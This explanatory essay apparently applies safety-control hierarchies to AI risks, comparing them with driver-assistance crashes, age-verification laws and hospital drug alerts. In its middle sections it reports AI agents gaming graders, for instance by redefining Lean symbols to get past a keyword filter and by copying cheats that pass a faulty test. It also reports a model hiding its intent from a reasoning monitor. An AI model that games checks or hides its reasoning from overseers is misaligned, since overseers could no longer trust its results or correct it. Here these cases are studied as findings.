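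Rules also cover uses that no designer foresaw. A firm that blocked ChatGPT to stop invented citations would miss many of them, because the block wouldn't affect other products. Vaquill found that roughly 30 to 40 of the 117 American lawyer entries that name a tool involve products sold specifically to lawyers. A rule to check every citation against the original decision applies to all of these products and their replacements, although its effect depends on how well lawyers follow it.

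A rule can also settle who is responsible. Under American federal court rules, the lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for its errors, even if a tool, paralegal or junior colleague made them. Without such a rule, the people involved could blame each other or the tool, and the client would have trouble getting compensation. Assigning responsibility doesn't directly prevent mistakes, but it gives the signing lawyer a reason to pay for something that does, such as a citation checker.

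Rules can also require structural limits. The Omnibus added a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Orrick says the ban covers systems made for this purpose, and also other systems where such images are foreseeable and reproducible because effective safeguards are missing. The developer of a general image generator therefore has a legal reason to build safeguards that work in use, and training its users would not be enough.

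The effect depends on which measures the rule promotes. The US health department recommends that medium and large healthcare organisations run annual security training and monthly fake phishing campaigns, both of which achieved little in San Diego. A hospital that follows this advice may spend money on courses instead of technical protection. The Delaware ruling creates a similar incentive, because the judge treated the firm's policy and training as exceptional circumstances and did not hold the firm jointly responsible. Other firms now have a good reason to train their staff but less reason to buy software that might have caught the invented quotations.

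A rule can also be addressed to fewer people. The company with the shared drive could tell 200 employees to read every plan the agent produces, but it would then rely on all of them every day. It could instead tell one administrator never to give an agent permission to delete files without a tested backup. That rule relies on one person when an account is set up, and an auditor can check the setting afterwards. It is still a conduct rule, but it needs far less continuing attention because the account's permissions limit what the agent can do.

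## Driver-assistance systems as a test of all three kinds of control

Carmakers have tried structural limits, warnings and conduct rules on one AI product, partial driving automation. The hazard is a car at speed, as in the rest of road safety, but the crashes usually involve a driver who stopped paying attention when they were supposed to be supervising the software.

A partially automated car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself, while the driver watches the road and takes over when the software misses something. Tesla's Autopilot controls the car's speed, keeps its distance from the car ahead and steers within the lane. Ford's BlueCruise does much the same and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some roads. Engineers class both as "Level 2", meaning that the software can't recognise or respond to some events and the driver remains responsible for them.

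### Why drivers stop watching

Decades of research across several industries support the conclusion that people are bad at this kind of supervision, according to *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report from the NTSB, the board that investigates US transport accidents. A driver whose car has handled a straight, quiet road for months comes to expect that it will handle the next mile too, and starts to look away. Programmers who approve an agent's commands without reading them have learned from experience to trust the agent in much the same way.

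A more capable system can make driver distraction worse. The NTSB cites research comparing two systems from the same carmaker. Drivers did more unrelated things at the wheel with the later system, which steered for longer without interruption. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes a study of Volvo's system in which some drivers multitasked more as they grew comfortable with it, while others were distracted from the start.

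Carmakers can respond in three ways. They can restrict where a driver can switch the feature on, which is a structural limit. They can monitor the driver and sound an alert when attention seems to lapse, which is a runtime warning. Or they can set out the driver's duties in the manual, which is a conduct rule. Some also add a lockout, a hard stop that disables the feature after the driver has ignored a series of alerts.

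### Autopilot's first fatal crash

In May 2016 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a semitrailer near Williston, Florida. Tesla had warned owners not to use Autopilot on divided highways with occasional intersections, like this one, but the software let them use it there at up to 90 miles per hour (PropertyCasualty360, 2017). The alerts were also weak. The car inferred attention from the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel, and it had detected any such force for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on.

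After the investigation reported in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the NTSB asked six carmakers to build in safeguards against using these systems in conditions they were not designed for. It also wanted NHTSA, the US vehicle-safety regulator, to develop a way to verify those safeguards, according to Traffic Technology Today. Tesla's own changes after the crash were to the alerts. ETSC's *US report urges better safeguards for automated cars following Tesla crash investigation* notes that Tesla shortened the time a driver could keep both hands off the wheel before an alert, and made the timing depend partly on road type.

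### What the regulator counted

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after 11 incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles. By the time it closed the investigation in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) treats 467 of them as relevant, and NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the breakdown.

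| What happened | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla struck something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | None listed |
| Driver turned off automatic steering, apparently by accident | 111 | None listed |
| Not counted: trial version of Full Self-Driving in use | 75 | 1 |
| Not counted: too little information | 131 | 4 |
| Not counted: other driver at fault, Autopilot not fully on, or other reasons | 283 | 11 |

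The 13 fatal crashes in the first row killed 14 people. The true number of relevant crashes could be higher than 467, since some of the 131 crashes that NHTSA could not assess may also be relevant.

Most of the drivers who hit something had time to react. For 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA could determine how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was at least five seconds in 59 of them and at least ten in 19. At 65 miles per hour, a car covers nearly 480 feet in five seconds. Yet in 82 percent of the incidents with data on braking, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

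These drivers had also satisfied Tesla's monitoring system. It counted a hand resting on the wheel as attention, so the alerts could work as intended while the driver looked elsewhere. NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier for pairing weak monitoring with a system that drivers could use so freely. It also criticised the name "Autopilot" and a design that turned automatic steering off whenever the driver tried to adjust the car's path. Other systems it tested let the driver steer and then resumed automatic steering.

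One of the fatal crashes closely resembled the Williston crash. In July 2023 a Tesla travelling at highway speed in Warrenton, Virginia, struck the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path on a rural highway with cross traffic. Tesla says it designed automatic steering for highways that vehicles enter and leave only by ramps, but seven years after the Williston crash it still relied on drivers to observe that restriction. If the software had enforced it, the Warrenton driver would have had to steer, though he or she might still have failed to see the truck.

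None of these figures is a crash rate. Tesla mostly learns of crashes by radio link when a device such as an airbag deploys, and airbags deploy in only 18 percent of crashes that police record. Comparing carmakers is even harder because they learn of crashes in different ways. Tesla submitted 2,439 reports of incidents involving partial automation between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85 percent of the national total, while most other carmakers submitted fewer than 32 each. But Tesla's cars report many crashes automatically, whereas Ford learned of one fatal BlueCruise crash from a post on an online forum nearly two weeks after it happened. The NTSB concluded that the national database probably misses many crashes.

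### The 2023 recall and its aftermath

On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, though it did not accept NHTSA's analysis. The remedy was a software update that made the visual alerts more prominent, made automatic steering simpler to turn on and off, and locked out drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The update also added checks when drivers used automatic steering outside the highways Tesla had designed it for, but still let them use it there.

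NHTSA opened a second inquiry in April 2024, this time into whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes after the update. Part of the remedy applied only if the owner opted in, and a driver could easily reverse it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that when NHTSA tested cars with the cabin camera covered, the alerts began no sooner than they had before the recall.

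Twenty crashes in four and a half months is a much slower pace than the 216 NHTSA had counted in the same three categories in roughly the year to August 2023, or about 17 a month. These counts are not enough to tell whether the update worked, because cars received it at different times, crash reports can arrive late, and nobody published how many miles the updated cars had driven.

Tesla had installed the update in 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8 percent of the recalled cars, by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). A road agency could never rebuild that share of its junctions in two years. But the figure only counts cars that received the software. The share of driving protected by its opt-in part could be far lower, as could the share in which the camera had a clear view of the driver.

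By late 2026 attention had largely moved to Full Self-Driving, a Tesla system that also obeys traffic signals and changes lanes but still requires an attentive driver. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after more than 50 reports of traffic violations and a series of crashes. In March 2026 it escalated a separate investigation into whether the system detects poor visibility and warns the driver. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) describes a congressman's letter about 43 videos, 17 of them from 2026, that appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas. The videos can't establish how common this is, but they suggest that some drivers still get past the monitoring.

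*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further deaths in November 2026 with one of the two systems on. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) described two earlier crashes of a different kind, in which the Teslas had been standing still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla redacted the reasons from the public reports, so outsiders can't tell whether the software failed or stopped the cars on purpose, for instance because a driver had not responded to alerts. The second possibility matters for the design of lockouts, because stopping a car in a fast lane doesn't protect anyone.

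### How drivers respond to alerts

The best evidence on alerts comes from a small IIHS study of 14 people who had never used partial automation. Each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Together they drove about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings (Malay Mail, 2024), or about one every three miles.

Drivers responded quickly to the warnings, in about three seconds on average, and only 72 warnings, fewer than 2 percent, escalated. But the usual response was to nudge the steering wheel, which silenced the alert whether or not the driver looked up. Many drivers learned the timing of the alerts, and some used it to keep doing whatever was distracting them. Drivers can therefore notice, understand and act on a warning without reducing the danger, if they can perform the required action without paying attention.

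The lockout had a mixed record. IIHS reports that 16 of the 72 escalations ended with the driver locked out of Autopilot, and that one driver accounted for 12 of these. Each lockout took the feature away from someone who was not responding, but that driver evidently did not learn from the first few to respond sooner. The study covered only 14 drivers using an older version of the software, so its results can't be used to estimate how often this would happen among Tesla owners today.

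Owners seem prepared to tolerate lockouts. In a survey described in IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, a slim majority of Autopilot and Cadillac Super Cruise owners who had experienced a lockout found it irritating, but most respondents agreed that lockouts would make them feel safer once they knew the purpose. Lockouts were better received than the seat-belt interlock was in 1974, perhaps because a locked-out driver can still drive the car.

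Carmakers can also design the steering to give the driver more to do. In a survey of 1,260 owners reported in IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, those whose cars allowed shared steering were 40 to 48 percent less likely to say they would stay hands-free when most people would feel uneasy. The answers are self-reported, and people who buy different makes may differ in other ways. If the effect is real, shared steering improves attention through design, without any message.

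### Two crashes inside an area limit

Ford's BlueCruise has the safeguards that the NTSB asked other carmakers to adopt in 2017. It works hands-free only on certain mapped highways with entrance and exit ramps, and a camera tracks the driver's eyes. Two fatal crashes still happened in early 2024, both at night on approved roads with the system in hands-free mode.

In San Antonio, a Ford travelling at about 74 miles per hour hit a stationary car and killed its driver. The camera would alert the Ford's driver after five continuous seconds of looking away, but even a brief glance at the road reset the timer. The software classed the last five seconds before the crash as attentive driving, although the Ford's driver spent four of them looking at the touchscreen and looked at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds.

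Euro NCAP, a European safety-rating programme, sets a stricter test for its top ratings. The car must react when glances away add up to 10 seconds in any 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The San Antonio driver had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash, so a system built to that standard should have given a warning. That warning might not have prevented the crash, because the driver had already received two alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before it, and had gone back to the touchscreen.

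The driver in the Philadelphia crash was impaired by alcohol and was probably also using a phone. The Ford was travelling at 72 miles per hour through a work zone with a 45 limit when it hit two stopped vehicles, killing their drivers. Investigators tested a similar car and found that its camera system recorded a person as looking through the windscreen when they were reading a phone held at the top of the steering wheel.

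The area limit worked in both cases, since the cars were on roads Ford had approved. But the map did not account for all of the system's weaknesses. Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car was traveling above 65 miles per hour, because false detections could make it brake for no reason. Ford's manual did not specifically mention this. A lower speed limit in a work zone did not by itself restrict BlueCruise. A limit based on speed as well as location would have matched the software's abilities more closely.

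More instruction would probably not have saved anyone. The NTSB found that unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor in these crashes or any of its earlier investigations of partial automation. It has asked Ford to keep automatic braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use and to keep speeds closer to the speed limit. Ford said it would take the recommendations seriously, Shepardson reported, and NHTSA had three investigations of BlueCruise pending.

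### Driverless services in mapped areas

Driverless taxis also keep to mapped areas, and their operators publish crash rates, usually beside a figure for human drivers. These rates don't isolate the effect of area limits. A driverless taxi also differs from a Tesla on Autopilot in its sensors, its software, its maintenance and the roads it uses, and it has no supervising driver whose attention can lapse. Any of these differences could explain a crash rate lower than that of human drivers.

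Isolating the effect of the area limit would require running the same cars with the same software inside and outside the mapped area, which no responsible operator would do on public roads. An operator could compare crash rates before and after enlarging its area, but the new streets might be more or less dangerous than the old ones. The published rates instead help show whether removing the human supervisor can be safer than trying to keep one alert.

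### Which failure each control addresses

An area limit restricts where drivers can use a system, while an alert addresses inattention on any road. For preventing use on the wrong road, the case supports ranking design above instructions. Tesla's instructions did not keep Autopilot off roads with cross traffic, whereas drivers using Ford's BlueCruise cannot switch on hands-free mode outside the map. The evidence is how the controls work and individual crashes, since nobody has compared crash rates with and without the limit. Ford's limit is also partial, because the mode that requires hands on the wheel works on most roads with suitable lane markings, at up to 113 miles per hour.

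When the driver looks away on an approved road, the area limit doesn't help, and an imperfect alert is better than none. Structural controls for that failure, such as a lower top speed or brakes that respond to stationary cars, act while the driver is still looking away. The NTSB calculated that braking 146 feet before impact would have slowed a car from 74 to about 39 miles per hour. In the crash data it cites, that drop in speed reduces the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76 percent to less than 1 percent. Brakes that reliably detected a stopped car at 74 miles per hour would therefore protect a driver who never looked up.

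Carmakers could also leave out partial automation, and drivers would lose convenience but perhaps little safety. A 2024 IIHS comparison, which the NTSB cites, found that Nissans and BMWs with partial automation crashed no less often than similar cars with only crash-avoidance systems. The cars were 2013 to 2019 models, and newer systems may do better.

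## Hazards that adapt, move elsewhere or cannot be separated from the benefit

The last two premises behind the ranking are that the hazard does not adapt to the control or move elsewhere, and that people can reduce the hazard without losing most of the benefit that comes with it. Crashes into a stopped car on a highway satisfy both. Better brakes on the approaching car do not cause the stopped car to move, and they do not prevent anyone from completing a trip. Many AI hazards violate one of these premises, and some violate both.

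### What energy has that other hazards lack

Crash researchers can measure energy in joules and know roughly how much of it a human body can absorb, so the NTSB could estimate how much the risk of serious injury would have fallen with earlier braking. Energy also doesn't adapt to a barrier, and it causes injury at one moment in a crash, so engineers know when the control has to act.

| Hazard | Unit with a known harmful level? | Responds to the control? | A moment at which to block it? |
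|---|---|---|---|
| Fast vehicle | Yes | No | Yes, before impact |
| Misuse by a determined person | No | Yes, the person rewords the request or goes elsewhere | Yes, at each request |
| False but plausible answer | No, only a count of errors | Not deliberately, but training can make errors harder to spot | Yes, if somebody recognises the error |
| Emotional dependence on a chatbot | No, only survey scores and hours of use | Sometimes, if the user changes to another chatbot | No |
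| Cheating that spreads between AI agents | No, only the share of agents that cheat | Yes, agents can find a new cheat | Yes, before other agents see it |

Counting a chatbot's errors measures hazard less well than measuring a crash's energy in joules. Giving the wrong year for a film harms nobody, but giving the wrong drug dose could kill. False answers don't adapt to get past a filter, but a developer can unintentionally make the remaining errors more convincing. Ziosi and colleagues note that training a model to win human approval can teach it to flatter users at the expense of the truth, and that even experts struggle to check its work on very hard problems. If reviewers mark down only the mistakes they notice, training may leave the others in place.

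Haddon, who invented the energy model, wrote in the 1973 paper that set out the ten strategies that people could approach pollutants, drugs and microorganisms in the same way. He included a case study on reducing mob damage to buildings such as the White House. Microbes become resistant to drugs, and a mob that finds one gate locked can try another. The strategies still suggest places to intervene against such hazards, but without a unit or a known threshold, planners can't use them to predict how much protection each intervention will give.

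### Hazards that respond to the control

A person who wants a chatbot's help with a crime can reword the request as often as the service allows. If a filter has a 90 percent chance of blocking each attempt, independently of the others, the chance that at least one gets through is 65 percent after ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and about 90 percent after 22.

Those figures are illustrative, and a good filter does much better. Anthropic's paid testers needed about 198,000 attempts to find one serious weakness. But whoever finds a weakness can use it again and tell others, so the error rate measured in a test may not last. An operator can close an account after three blocked attempts, which would reduce the 65 percent to 27 percent (1 − 0.9³), at least until the person opens another account.

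AI agents can probe a control in the same way. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents at Google's AI laboratory that worked on mathematical problems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The program that graded their proofs had a keyword filter that blocked four Lean commands. One agent noticed that the filter didn't block a feature for redefining symbols. It used this feature to change the meaning of the symbols in an unproven conjecture, which made the conjecture trivially true without changing its text. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looked for techniques. The group eventually "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

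The list of four forbidden commands was a structural limit, and the agents got around it. A better structural limit would accept only features that engineers have checked, as the form in the email example accepts only fixed fields, but it would probably also reject some legitimate proofs. The instruction not to cheat, the closest thing here to a conduct rule, had already failed with 14 of the 100 agents.

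Some controls lose their value because developers train on them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues on reward hacking. An AI system reward hacks when it earns a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning could detect this cheating. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward and optimized heavily for it, the model kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid its intent. A developer can avoid this by using the monitor only to observe, but then needs another way to correct what it detects.

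A structural limit is less useful when people adapt to it, but it may still rank above warnings and education. Someone determined to misuse a model will click past a warning and won't attend a course, so neither does much to stop them. Adaptation does mean more upkeep, because a filter that people keep attacking needs far more repair than a roadside guardrail.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

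Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents to find out what makes one agent copy another's cheating. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code to satisfy particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents could honestly submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault, or they could cheat by writing code that returned the expected wrong answer.

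In most of the experiments, the agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' code, which showed whether the system had accepted or rejected each submission. The results below are all for one model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, but come from separate experiments with slightly different set-ups.

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
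| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, with a warning from an honest agent | 82% |
| A cheat with no label, with the same warning | 20% |

The reviewer in the fifth row approved only one of 172 cheats, so almost none reached the finished product. But the rejected code stayed in the record, where other agents could see a method that passed the faulty test, and a third of the agents who saw it went on to cheat.

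Rejecting cheats is still worthwhile, because the reviewer also judges the copies. If 1,000 agents saw a rejected cheat and 34 percent copied it, a reviewer that missed one cheat in 172 would let through about two. If the agents had worked alone and cheated 7 percent of the time, it would let through fewer than one. Copying turns a rare event into hundreds of attempts to get past the same reviewer, so any flaw in the reviewer affects many submissions at once.

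Warnings worked better here than the ranking would suggest, provided they came early. In one experiment without labels, a message in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule reduced cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. In another, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and two after a second. Position also mattered, since an honest agent's note made no difference when it appeared in the record above its code instead of in the chat. These agents don't get tired of messages as programmers do, so the results are weak evidence of how well warnings work on people.

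Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest code of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. The share of agents cheating rose from 11 percent in the next round to 30 percent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the others. When honest agents posted warnings, the share after three rounds was 12 percent. The cheating did not carry over to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule. It carried over more within a single conversation, where 70 percent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those who had first seen an empty record.

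Unlike the models that copied cheats, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. With a sample this small, its true rate of cheating could still be as high as about 4 percent, and Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But the result shows that trained behaviour can stop cheating from spreading where a filter on submissions doesn't.

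There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents that used exploits suggested by other agents on a message board. The foundation thinks the agents would probably not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have encouraged existing behaviour more than it created it. Vaid's experiments avoid that problem by randomising what each agent sees, but they cover only programming tasks with one faulty test.

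Most of the remedies that follow from the experiments are design changes. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and letting honest agents warn the team before then. An operator could also delete rejected cheats from the shared record, which would apply Haddon's strategy of separating the source of harm from whatever it could damage. Nobody has tested this yet, and it would hide useful information, since agents learn from one another's failed attempts.

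### Harm that moves to another product

A person whom one chatbot refuses can ask another. To allow for such displacement, the formula for reach and effect needs one more term:

harm prevented = reach × effect × (1 − displacement)

Displacement here is the share of the blocked harm that happens anyway. Suppose that a developer can either block harmful requests, which stops 90 percent of them, or show a warning that deters 25 percent. Both would apply to every request, and nobody whom the warning deters tries again elsewhere. These figures are illustrative. The block and the warning prevent the same amount of harm when:

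0.90 × (1 − d) = 0.25, so d = 1 − 0.25/0.90 ≈ 0.72

The block falls level with the warning once about 72 percent of the people it stops succeed somewhere else.

| Blocked requests that succeed elsewhere | Prevented by the block, per 1,000 harmful requests | Prevented by the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 900 | 250 |
| 50% | 450 | 250 |
| 72% | 252 | 250 |
| 80% | 180 | 250 |
| 100% | 0 | 250 |

The break-even point depends on the assumptions. If the block covered only 60 percent of requests while the warning covered all of them, the two would be equally effective at 54 percent displacement. If instead a fifth of the people deterred by the warning also went elsewhere, the block would be more effective until displacement reached 78 percent.

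The severity of the harm can matter more than either. If the other product is less capable and a request there does half the harm, the block prevents more harm than the warning even if everybody moves. If the other product has no safeguards and a request there does twice the harm, the block and the warning prevent equal harm at 36 percent displacement, and above 50 percent the block results in more harm than doing nothing.

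Displacement on this scale occurs. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) studied laws in 25 US states that require pornography sites to verify that visitors are adults. In most of those states, Pornhub, the largest site, responded by blocking all visitors. Other large sites ignored the laws. The study used browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 computers and phones to compare browsing before and after the block with browsing in states that had no block.

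Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the leading sites, about 50 were on sites that never restricted access. Of the other 50 hours, 30 continued through virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location, 10 moved to sites without age checks, and 10 stopped. Four-fifths of the restricted activity therefore continued. At that rate, the 90 percent block in the example would prevent less harm than the warning.

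Strictly, only the 10 hours that moved to other sites are displacement. The block failed to stop the 30 hours through private networks. Reach was therefore 50 percent, effect was 40 percent (20 of the 50 restricted hours left the restricted sites) and displacement was 50 percent (10 of those 20 hours), which again gives a reduction of 10 percent (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5). A regulator could reduce displacement by enforcing the law against more sites but would need different measures against private networks.

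The panel contained only adults, whereas the laws are meant to protect children, who may have less money and skill to get round a block. It also missed visits in private browsing mode. Still, the study shows that tracking only the product with the control is misleading. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* found that, under the same kind of law, searches for a major compliant site had fallen by about 51 percent after three months, while searches for non-compliant sites and virtual private networks rose, so the first figure alone would greatly overstate the law's success.

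An AI developer that counts refused requests is in the same position, because it can't see what users do after they leave. It could learn more by having testers try the refused requests on rival products and counting how many are answered. Most requests for common material, such as insults or a fake review, would probably succeed. Users who want help that only the most capable models can give may have no alternative, at least until a rival or a freely downloadable model catches up. Displacement is therefore likely to be lowest for the abilities that worry developers most, which is a good reason to put the strongest blocks on those abilities.

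Displacement also doesn't justify replacing a block with a warning unless someone has checked where the harm goes. If the company with the shared drive denies its agent permission to delete, employees will delete some files by hand. Some of those deletions will be mistakes, but they will do less harm, because an employee who deletes ten files knows more about them than an agent clearing ten thousand.

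### When the dangerous ability is also the useful one

Some AI abilities are dual-use, meaning they serve both good and harmful purposes. Finding a flaw in a bank's software takes the same skill whether the user means to repair the flaw or exploit it. Ziosi and colleagues write that filtering training data is difficult partly because harm depends on context. They also list the cost of filtering, its errors and the many languages on the internet.

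The calculation should also include the lost benefit. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful. A filter blocks 90 of them, but half of those succeed elsewhere, so it prevents 45. If it also wrongly blocks 2 percent of the harmless requests, about 2,000 people lose a useful answer, or about 44 for each harmful request prevented. The warning from the earlier example would prevent 25 harmful requests and block nobody. The filter therefore prevents 20 more than the warning, with about 100 useful answers lost for each additional harmful request prevented.

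Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on how severe the harm is. Doctors who order drugs by computer see so many alerts that they ignore many of them. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania measured a similar trade-off in a trial of a stronger control for one dangerous pair of drugs, the blood thinner warfarin and an antibiotic sold as Bactrim, which together make bleeding much more likely. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, their "nearly hard stop" blocked the order unless the doctor certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to this system or to the existing one, in which a pharmacist intervened.

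The stop was very effective. After 57.2 percent of its alerts, clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 13.5 percent in the comparison group. But the university's ethics board ended the trial after six months because four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed, though none were harmed. The board had at first rejected the study because it thought the stop was so clearly beneficial that denying it to the comparison group would be unethical.

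The stop fired 194 times. For every 100 alerts, it led clinicians to drop about 44 more orders than the existing system did, and it delayed treatment for about two patients. The trial measured orders, not bleeding, so the stop's success rate alone can't establish whether it did more good than harm. If a serious bleed and a delay are equally bad, the good outweighed the harm only if at least one in 21 of the extra dropped orders would have caused a serious bleed.

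Part of the difficulty was that the combination is sometimes right. About 300 patients a year at the university's hospitals received both drugs, including some with HIV who needed the antibiotic. A rule based only on the drugs' names could not separate those patients from the rest. The hospitals kept the older arrangement, in which a pharmacist calls when both drugs are ordered and can ask about the patient. This is slower than software and depends on a person, but the pharmacist can tell whether the order is a mistake or the patient needs both drugs.

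Strom concluded that hospitals should test such systems as they test treatments, because the systems can have side effects. Softer controls can also have side effects. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies, almost all of which reported better prescribing. But after one hospital introduced an alert to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery, surgical wound infections rose.

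The trial doesn't overturn the ranking, because putting design first doesn't imply that the strictest block is best. But it does show that a block on a dual-use ability needs a quick override for people with a good reason, like the 15-second button in New York's speed-limited cars, and someone to count the good uses it stops. For example, a company that forbids its agent to delete files should know how its security staff would remove an infected file outside working hours.

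### Harm with no moment at which to block it

Filters check requests and answers as they arrive, so they work best when a single exchange is harmful by itself. Ziosi and colleagues point out that harm often builds up over many exchanges. They cite a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. Over several months and many separate chats, ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times and given the teenager harmful advice. Some of those messages were dangerous enough for a filter to stop individually, but a system that checked each chat separately would have missed how often suicide came up.

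Emotional dependence can grow without any message that a filter should stop. If someone talks to a companion chatbot for 20 minutes a day and that time grows by 3 percent a week, after a year they will be talking to it for more than an hour and a half a day. Each week looks like the one before, and every conversation may be kind. Tests before release rarely catch this because most cover short exchanges.

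Engineering controls can still work when harm builds up slowly. Workers exposed to radiation wear badges that record their total dose, and employers move them to other work before it gets too high. This is possible because radiation dose has a standard unit and safety bodies have agreed on limits. A developer could likewise keep a running total of a user's hours or conversations about self-harm, and slow the product down or bring in a person when the total passes a threshold. But the developer would have little evidence for choosing that threshold, and someone who uses the product for two hours a day might be dependent on it or might be practicing a foreign language. The developer would also have to store sensitive information about its users.

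The same problem arises with stress at work. The Australian state of Victoria's *Occupational Health and Safety (Psychological Health) Regulations 2025* took effect on 1 December 2025. They cover psychosocial hazards, which are features of work that can cause psychological responses that harm employees' mental or physical health. The *VPS employer guide* (2025) from VGSO, the state government's lawyers, lists 15 examples, including bullying, high job demands, low job control and poor support.

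The regulations keep part of the traditional ranking of controls. According to WorkSafe Victoria's *Frequently asked questions*, an employer must first eliminate the risk if that is reasonably practicable. If it is not, the employer must reduce the risk by changing the management of work, the equipment, the systems of work, the work design or the environment, by giving information, instruction or training, or by combining these. An employer may rely on training alone only if none of the other changes is reasonably practicable. When training is combined with other controls, it must not be the predominant one.

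WorkSafe Victoria says the traditional hierarchy is less well suited to these hazards. A physical guard, for example, can't reduce an unreasonable workload. The new version has no separate levels for substitution, engineering controls or protective equipment, and it doesn't rank the five kinds of change to work against one another. It still puts changing the work ahead of instructing the worker. For high job demands, the official code suggests achievable targets and enough staff, and a course on coping with pressure would not be enough by itself.

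NIOSH has similarly adapted the hierarchy for workers' general health and well-being: eliminate, substitute, redesign, educate, encourage. This list also drops protective equipment and puts changes to working conditions above education. Both safety bodies therefore kept the hierarchy's broad division but gave up its finer steps when they adapted it to slow, non-mechanical harm.

The Victorian rules also address hazards with no single moment at which to act. An employer must review its controls when somebody reports a psychological injury or hazard, when new information appears, and before changing a work process in a way that may alter the risk. VGSO adds that hazards do more harm together than alone, so employers must consider how they combine. A companion chatbot provider could likewise review its product after complaints or before releasing a new version, and could change the features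 that encourage long sessions instead of waiting for a message to block.

No one knows how well any of this works. The rules have been in force for a year, and WorkSafe plans to review them after five. An earlier draft would have required employers with more than 50 staff to report complaints of bullying, sexual harassment and violence every six months, but the final version dropped this. WorkSafe will therefore have less evidence to judge the ranking it has written into law.

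### What hospitals made of the ranking

In *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017) asked more broadly whether the workplace hierarchy suits healthcare at all. They studied 42 safety measures that clinical teams in four British hospitals had planned between 2014 and 2016. The teams had looked for hazards in advance, in areas such as blood clots, sepsis and medication errors. Two researchers sorted the measures by NIOSH's five levels.

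| Level | Measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | 0 | None |
| Substitution | 1 | One standard pump in place of several devices for preventing clots |
| Engineering | 6 | Software that holds a prescription until a pharmacist checks it |
| Administrative | 35 | Staff training; a trolley stocked with equipment for treating sepsis |
| Protective equipment | 0 | None |

Thirty-five of the 42 measures were weak by the hierarchy's standard. Liberati and colleagues acknowledge that this could be because hospitals are bad at designing safety measures, but they give three reasons why the hierarchy itself may be at fault.

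They object first that it sorts measures by their outward form. "Training" covers both a lecture and a group simulation of an emergency, which can have very different effects. The sepsis trolley is a physical object that puts the right equipment within reach, yet it was placed at the same level as a poster about the best-performing staff. The two researchers initially disagreed about six of the 42 measures, so the sorting is fairly consistent, but that doesn't make the levels meaningful.

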